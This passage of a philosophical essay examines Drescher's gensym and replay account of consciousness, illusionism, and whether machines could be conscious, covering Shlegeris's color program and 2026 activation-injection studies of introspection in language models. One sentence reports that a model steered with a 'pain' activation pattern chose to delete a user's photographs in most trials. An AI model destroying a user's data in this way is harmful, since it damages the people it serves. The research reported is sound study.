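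Dennett would object to Drescher's use of the word "qualia". He accepts that conscious experience is real and has properties, but denies that it has the ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly known properties that philosophers have attributed to qualia. Drescher's labels don't fit that description well either. The person who has a label can't describe it, but an outside observer might, so it isn't private. Much of what the person can report about it concerns its relations to other labels, which doesn't suggest an intrinsic quality. The person also knows it through a memory system, rather than directly. Dennett compares keeping the word "qualia" to using "élan vital", the name of a discredited life force, as a name for DNA. A biologist could do that, but it would be foolish. He and Drescher seem to disagree more about terminology than about how minds work.

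By Frankish's standards, Drescher is probably a strong illusionist. Drescher's gensym-like labels are roughly what Frankish calls quasi-phenomenal properties, physical features of the brain that people take for simple felt qualities. Frankish also suspects that many theories that officially explain phenomenal properties really explain why people would judge that they have them, a description that fits the gensym model. When scientists discovered that colors depend on minds, they redefined colors as whatever properties cause our color sensations instead of concluding that tomatoes have no color. Frankish allows that we could likewise redefine phenomenal properties as whatever causes us to represent our experiences as having a feel. Drescher's labels would then qualify, but Frankish thinks it might be wiser for scientists to abandon the term.

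Clark (2019), in *Locating Consciousness*, denies that there is any illusion here. In his view, qualities are distinguished by having no discernible parts. A person who looks at primary red and finds no components in it is not mistaken, because no components are available to her.

Clark's point exposes a gap in the gensym model. A gensym leaves a program without information about parts, but it doesn't produce the belief that there are no parts, let alone the belief that the program has encountered an indescribable quality. Ordinary Lisp programs use gensyms without forming such beliefs. Some further step has to turn missing information into a false belief, and *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser 2017) includes two ideas about what it might be. The first is the philosopher David Armstrong's 1968 proposal that people sometimes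 move from not perceiving that a thing has some feature to perceiving that it lacks the feature. The second is from a 2012 paper by Richard Loosemore, who imagines a mind that analyzes each concept through related ones, so that "chair" leads to "legs" and "seat". "Red" connects straight to the senses and leads to no simpler concept, but the mind still concludes that red is *something* and takes it to be an extra property of experience.

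Gaps like this support a complaint Chalmers made in a February 2017 online Q&A, quoted by Muehlhauser. Chalmers counted Drescher among the illusionists, along with Dennett, Nicholas Humphrey and Michael Graziano. He said they had offered elements of an explanation of why people judge themselves to be conscious, but that these were usually very sketchy and didn't seem adequate to explain the behavior. He criticized his own attempt almost as harshly, and thought philosophers and scientists of all views could contribute. Marinsek and Gazzaniga, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, suggest that there may be many separate illusions, each with its own mechanism. If so, the gensym model might explain ineffability without having to explain everything else.

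Whether Drescher is a weak or a strong illusionist may be largely a verbal question. A weak illusionist could say that the labels are qualia and that we wrongly take them to be simple, while a strong illusionist could say that there are no qualia, only labels that we mistake for them. They would agree about what happens in the brain, which beliefs are false and what people will say. Frankish challenged weak illusionists to say what more there is to qualia than this, and Drescher's model includes nothing more.

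Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, would leave Drescher less choice. He argues that if physicalism is true, phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion, and no position in between is tenable. (He himself accepts the illusion and rejects physicalism.) Whether that follows depends on what "phenomenal consciousness" means, and Niikawa, in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, lists several ways of introducing the term. One is to direct attention inward and point at one's own experience. Drescher can say that whatever we pick out this way exists and consists of replayed labels. Another is to use thought experiments such as the zombie. If the term means whatever a zombie would lack, he has to say that there is no such thing. Neither answer would persuade Porter, because he thinks the labels leave out the very blue he finds when he looks inward.

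## What the model implies about conscious machines

If an event becomes conscious when other parts of a system replay a record of it, then consciousness doesn't require neurons. A machine that recorded its own mental events in the right way and replayed them would be conscious too. Few people would accept that every machine with a memory is conscious, so whether this conclusion is plausible depends on what "the right way" means.

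### Thermostats, planners and sneezes

In his 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Drescher distinguished situation-action systems from prediction-value systems. A situation-action system responds to each situation with a fixed rule. Thermostats work like this, and perhaps insects do. A prediction-value system predicts the effects of each action open to it, values the possible outcomes, and chooses the action with the highest expected value:

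$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid s, a)\,V(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid s, a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(o)$ is the value of that outcome. A thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room falls below 19 degrees. A prediction-value controller would instead estimate how warm the room would be in an hour with and without the heating, then weigh comfort against the fuel bill.

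Drescher thinks that pure situation-action systems probably have no experience. Muehlhauser suggested that adding some set of algorithms could make such a system conscious of its own fixed responses, and Drescher agreed. Sneezing is a reflex, yet there is something it is like to sneeze. The Camcorder model explains this easily, because the rest of the mind can record a reflex even if the reflex involves no prediction.

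They also considered whether prediction could exist without valuation, as it may in athymhormia, a condition in which patients lose almost all motivation. Drescher's requirement allows for this, because he thinks experience needs at least the sort of modeling that could serve a prediction-value system, whether or not it currently does. He offered these views as pre-theoretical intuitions. They don't follow from the Camcorder model, since a system could record and replay events without predicting anything.

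Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley reached a similar division in 2003, also by asking how to design a mind. *The meta-problem and the transfer of knowledge between theories of consciousness* (Kvassay, 2019) describes their three layers. A reactive layer can't represent alternatives, a deliberative layer can reason about actions it hasn't taken, and a reflective layer monitors the deliberation and interrupts it when it gets stuck. The states of the monitoring process may be too complex and change too fast for the system's behavior to reflect them fully, which would make its experience partly ineffable. Sloman and Chrisley predicted that some robots built this way would "discover qualia and be puzzled about them".

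### A program that can't describe its colors

In 2017 Buck Shlegeris wrote a small Python program for Open Philanthropy that produces some of the answers a puzzled robot might give. A user can tell the program that it has "experienced" a color or ask it a question. Each color is a number from 0 to 255 on a wheel, so 255 and 0 are neighbors. The program stores the numbers in order, but the theorem prover that answers questions, Z3, receives only the differences between them.

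Suppose the first color was 20, the second 25, the third 150 and the fourth 20 again. If the user asks whether the first and fourth colors were the same, the program answers yes. It can also work out that the first was more like the second than the third. But if the user asks whether the fourth color was 20, it answers "I don't know", although the number is in its memory. This part follows Drescher's gensyms and Chalmers's similar account of lost information. The hidden number corresponds to the gensym's name.

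The program also treats an inverted spectrum as possible. Z3 has an axiom that other agents experience the same relations between colors. When the user asks whether two agents must experience a given hue alike, Z3 finds that its axioms allow them to experience it either the same way or differently. That is correct, because rotating or flipping the color wheel leaves every difference between hues unchanged, as it did for the engineer's six-hue creatures.

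The program's remaining human-like judgment is that nobody can be mistaken about their own experience. It comes from a theory by the philosopher François Kammerer, which Muehlhauser proposed for the program. According to Kammerer, people have an innate theory of how perception works, in which someone has a false experience of a thing when they are affected exactly as if the thing were there, but it isn't. Being affected exactly as if you had a headache would already be having one, so a false experience of a headache is a contradiction. Shlegeris gave Z3 a version of this innate theory, and the judgment followed.

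The exercise shows that quite simple machinery can produce these judgments, but not that people arrive at them in the same way. Muehlhauser didn't think the program was close to deserving moral concern, nor did he find it a compelling answer to critics who say that functionalist and illusionist theories lack detail. He had hoped for a series of richer programs that would eventually make it hard to name any feature of human consciousness they lacked. But much of the code served only to make the theorem prover work, and writing it clarified the theories less often than he had expected. He also concluded that explaining even ten mechanisms would take so long that very few people would read the explanation, and Open Philanthropy took the project no further.

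Shlegeris couldn't use Z3's logic to directly express claims about how an agent reasons, so his program leaves out Armstrong's proposal about how people get from missing information to a false belief. This matters for Drescher because his gensym model lacks the same step.

### Is a program that reads its own log conscious?

On a loose reading of the Camcorder model, a web server is conscious of its full disk if it writes "disk full" to a log and another process reads the log and deletes some old files. Many ordinary programs keep a record of their own states and read it back in this way.

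The philosopher Georges Rey made a general version of this objection in 1983, and Muehlhauser quotes it at length. Rey described a computer with a formal language to think in, rules for forming hypotheses from evidence, a decision theory with some basic preferences, and connections to sensors and motors. He thought it could feasibly be built and would count as thinking, but denied that it would be conscious, because the program was "just far too trivial". He pointed out that several definitions of consciousness from the scientific literature applied to almost any information-processing system, including the game-playing programs of his day.

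Rey also pointed out that human minds do a lot of sophisticated work unconsciously. In a 1973 experiment by Lackner and Garrett, words that people didn't notice in one ear affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the other. Drescher has a good answer to this part of the argument. On his model, intelligent processing is unconscious unless the system records and replays it.

The complaint about triviality is harder to answer. Requiring smart recordings does rule out the web server, because "disk full" means something to the programmer but the server has no concept of a disk that it uses for anything else. Requiring prediction as well doesn't rule out much more. Rey's computer is already a prediction-value system, since it forms hypotheses and acts on its preferences. A chess program can also predict replies and assign values to positions. A programmer could make it record, in the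 terms it uses for planning, that it considered giving up a bishop and rejected the idea because it expected to lose the game. Its planner could then consult that record ten moves later. The program would seem to meet every condition Drescher has stated, but most people would still say it isn't conscious.

Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Minimal Instantiation in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) and raises it against higher-order theories. Their defenders can say that the machine represents itself in the wrong way, that it has no genuine thoughts to represent, or that consciousness requires something further, or they can accept that consciousness is much more common than people assume. Drescher has the same choices. Requiring something further fits best with the 2016 conversation. There, Muehlhauser treated the Camcorder and gensyms as parts of a larger design that would also need some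 self-modeling, and Drescher agreed that the approach might be productive. In that case, requiring smart recordings and prediction rules out some machines, but having both isn't enough for consciousness.

One could instead doubt Rey's intuition, because a single neuron looks trivial too and people have little experience judging which programs have minds. Schwitzgebel has another argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about simple programs. The evidence for theories of this kind comes from humans and other vertebrates. Even if replay always accompanies consciousness in people, it might produce consciousness only in combination with biological features that machines lack, and other kinds of systems might be conscious without replay. The late-cue experiments have the same limitation, since all their participants were human.

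### A machine that recalls its own signals

Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine*, propose a design that resembles Drescher's in several ways, although they don't cite him. They imagine a machine shut in a room with an array of lights and an array of buttons. The lights are its only source of information about the world, and it acts by pressing the buttons. Some lights are good for the machine and others are bad.

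The machine first learns rules of the form "if light 1 is on and I press button A, light 2 will come on". When one group of lights reliably predicts another, the machine treats their common cause as an object, just as the look and feel of a football together suggest a ball. It presses buttons to get more information when its predictions are poor, and it prioritizes rules about the good and bad lights. So far, the machine is a prediction-value system and closely resembles Drescher's early schema mechanism, which learned the effects of its own actions.

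When a prediction fails, several rules may have recommended the same button, and the machine can't tell which one to correct unless it can go back to the lights that prompted the recommendation. Li and Zhang therefore give it a button that switches an earlier group of lights back on, along with a light indicating that the signals come from memory. This is their counterpart to replay, and it has a clear purpose. It is less abstract than Drescher's version because the machine reactivates the signals themselves rather than consulting a description of the event. But the machine recalls only groups with predictive power, which are the groups it already uses to pick out objects.

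Recalling the same past signals always gives the same result, so the machine posits an object behind them, as it does for any other predictable group of signals. Li and Zhang identify this object with a quale. Their proposal gives the machine a reason to believe in a quality at all, which bare gensyms don't.

Li and Zhang also explain ineffability differently from Drescher. Drescher thinks people can't describe a sensation because they can't see how it is put together. Li and Zhang's machine would have trouble even with full access to its own signals, because it couldn't point to them for anyone else. Two people can agree on the word "rectangle" because they can both point at rectangles, but neither can point at the other's internal signals. Li and Zhang then infer that the recalled object can't be reduced to anything physical. This seems mistaken, because an engineer who opened the room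 could describe every light and wire. The machine can't give that description because of its own limits, as Drescher says of people.

Like Drescher, Li and Zhang hold that a system is conscious of an event only if it records the event. They apply this to blindsight, in which patients with damage to the visual cortex can find their way around obstacles while insisting they see nothing. In Li and Zhang's account, the relevant signals occur but the patient never records them.

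Their test is whether a system can describe as many key features of consciousness as people can, without having learned about consciousness from outside. If it can, they argue, we should be as confident that it is conscious as we are that other people are. They present this as a sufficient condition, so a system that fails could still be conscious. Shlegeris's program wouldn't pass, because he supplied the theory behind one of its judgments. Current large language models can't pass either, because their training text is full of people talking about consciousness. Li and Zhang haven't built their machine. Our confidence that other people are conscious also rests on their having brains like ours, which the machine wouldn't have.

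### Introspection in language models

A language model can repeat what people say about their inner lives, so researchers need to check its reports against its actual states. They do this by changing the model's activations, the large arrays of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can find the pattern associated with a concept such as "bread", add it to the activations, and see whether the model reports anything unusual.

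Lindsey (2026) used this method on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the added concept about 20% of the time, and the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials where no concept was added. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model answered that it was an accident, but when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations before that word, the model said the word was intended. Its answer evidently drew on a trace of its earlier state. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, that the mechanisms may be shallow, and that the experiments don't address subjective experience.

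Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, separated the event from the report more strictly. They added a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed it and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The wording of the first turn was fixed in advance, so only the stored activations could contain evidence of the injection. At first, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. With another prompt, the researchers could identify from a late layer which of nine concepts they had added. This worked almost every time for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread".

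These results have less exciting explanations. Injection also shifted the answers to some confusing factual questions, in several conditions more than it shifted the answers about injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it, and tend to guess common, concrete concepts. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models couldn't reliably tell tampering with their internal states from manipulation of the input text, which suggests they are sensitive to anomalies in general. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran many of these experiments on a wide range of models and called the overall picture "fairly messy". He thinks other factors explain much of the apparent introspection in open models, while outsiders can't directly test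 the most promising closed ones.

A trace of an event is also much easier to produce than a report of it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a simple classifier identified the sentence from the activations 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. By the end of base training, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even before training, when the weights were random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time.

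Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found a similar gap for a state that might matter morally. Other researchers had identified an activation pattern in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. Ferrara added this pattern while models did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed, with pain as one of five possible answers. Qwen2.5-32B never chose pain in 2,880 trials with an added pattern. Yet a classifier could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The pattern also affected the model's choices between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain pattern and 16% to 29% under the sadness pattern. It is unclear whether the pattern represents pain. When a model completed sentences beginning "I feel:", the pattern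 produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but no words for physical pain.

Nobody seems to have applied the Camcorder to these experiments, so this reading is an inference. The stored activations would be the record, and a report that draws on them would be the replay. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this. A model that detects a change but can't identify it is roughly like a program comparing two gensyms. Ferrara's pattern would probably count as an unconscious event, because it influences the model's behavior but the model doesn't represent it as something that happened to it. An untrained network's traces can't be smart recordings, because the network has no concepts with which to record anything. Drescher requires a recording to describe events in the system's own concepts, and none of the experiments establishes that a trained model's traces do this.

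Even a clear case of replay wouldn't settle whether a machine is conscious for people who think consciousness depends on something other than computation. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in different families of theories. For current language models, its output ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn against reading this as an estimated range for the probability of consciousness, because it reflects the assumptions they chose.

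### Pain and moral status

Drescher thinks people are wired to avoid certain sensations, notice this tendency in their own thoughts and emotions, and then mistake it for a property of the sensations. Many philosophers hold instead that pain is bad in itself and that people avoid it because they recognize this. If Drescher is right, an engineer who wants to know whether a machine's pain is bad for it doesn't have to look for a separate property of badness. A machine that avoided certain states and could replay its own reactions to them might well conclude that those states were bad in themselves.

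Drescher finds possible support in pain asymbolia, a condition in which patients seem to receive normal pain signals but have no drive to avoid what causes them. In computational terms, something has disconnected the sensation from the usual avoidance. This is good evidence that the sensation can occur without the avoidance, but weaker evidence that badness is *only* a tendency to avoid. A critic can say that these patients have lost the unpleasantness of pain, and that the unpleasantness was what was bad in itself.

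Drescher's view of moral status draws on what he calls subjunctive reciprocity, which he develops in the seventh chapter of *Good and Real*, and doesn't rest on pain or even on consciousness. Roughly, an agent has reason to treat others well because, if it did, others who reason as it does would treat it well too, even where its choice doesn't cause theirs. On this approach, phenomenal consciousness as people usually conceive of it might or might not be necessary for moral status. A machine that could take part in such reciprocity might therefore have moral status without having any experience. People who care about mice because mice can suffer will probably think that an account of moral status should start with suffering instead.

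Drescher expects such disagreements to outlast a complete science of consciousness, since people who agreed about every algorithm could still value the systems differently. One way to reveal those values, discussed in the conversation with Open Philanthropy, is to change one feature of a system at a time and ask whether its moral claim changes. For example, one could start with a machine that replays its pains and tries to escape them, then cut the link between pain and avoidance, as asymbolia seems to do in people. One could then restore that link and remove the replay.
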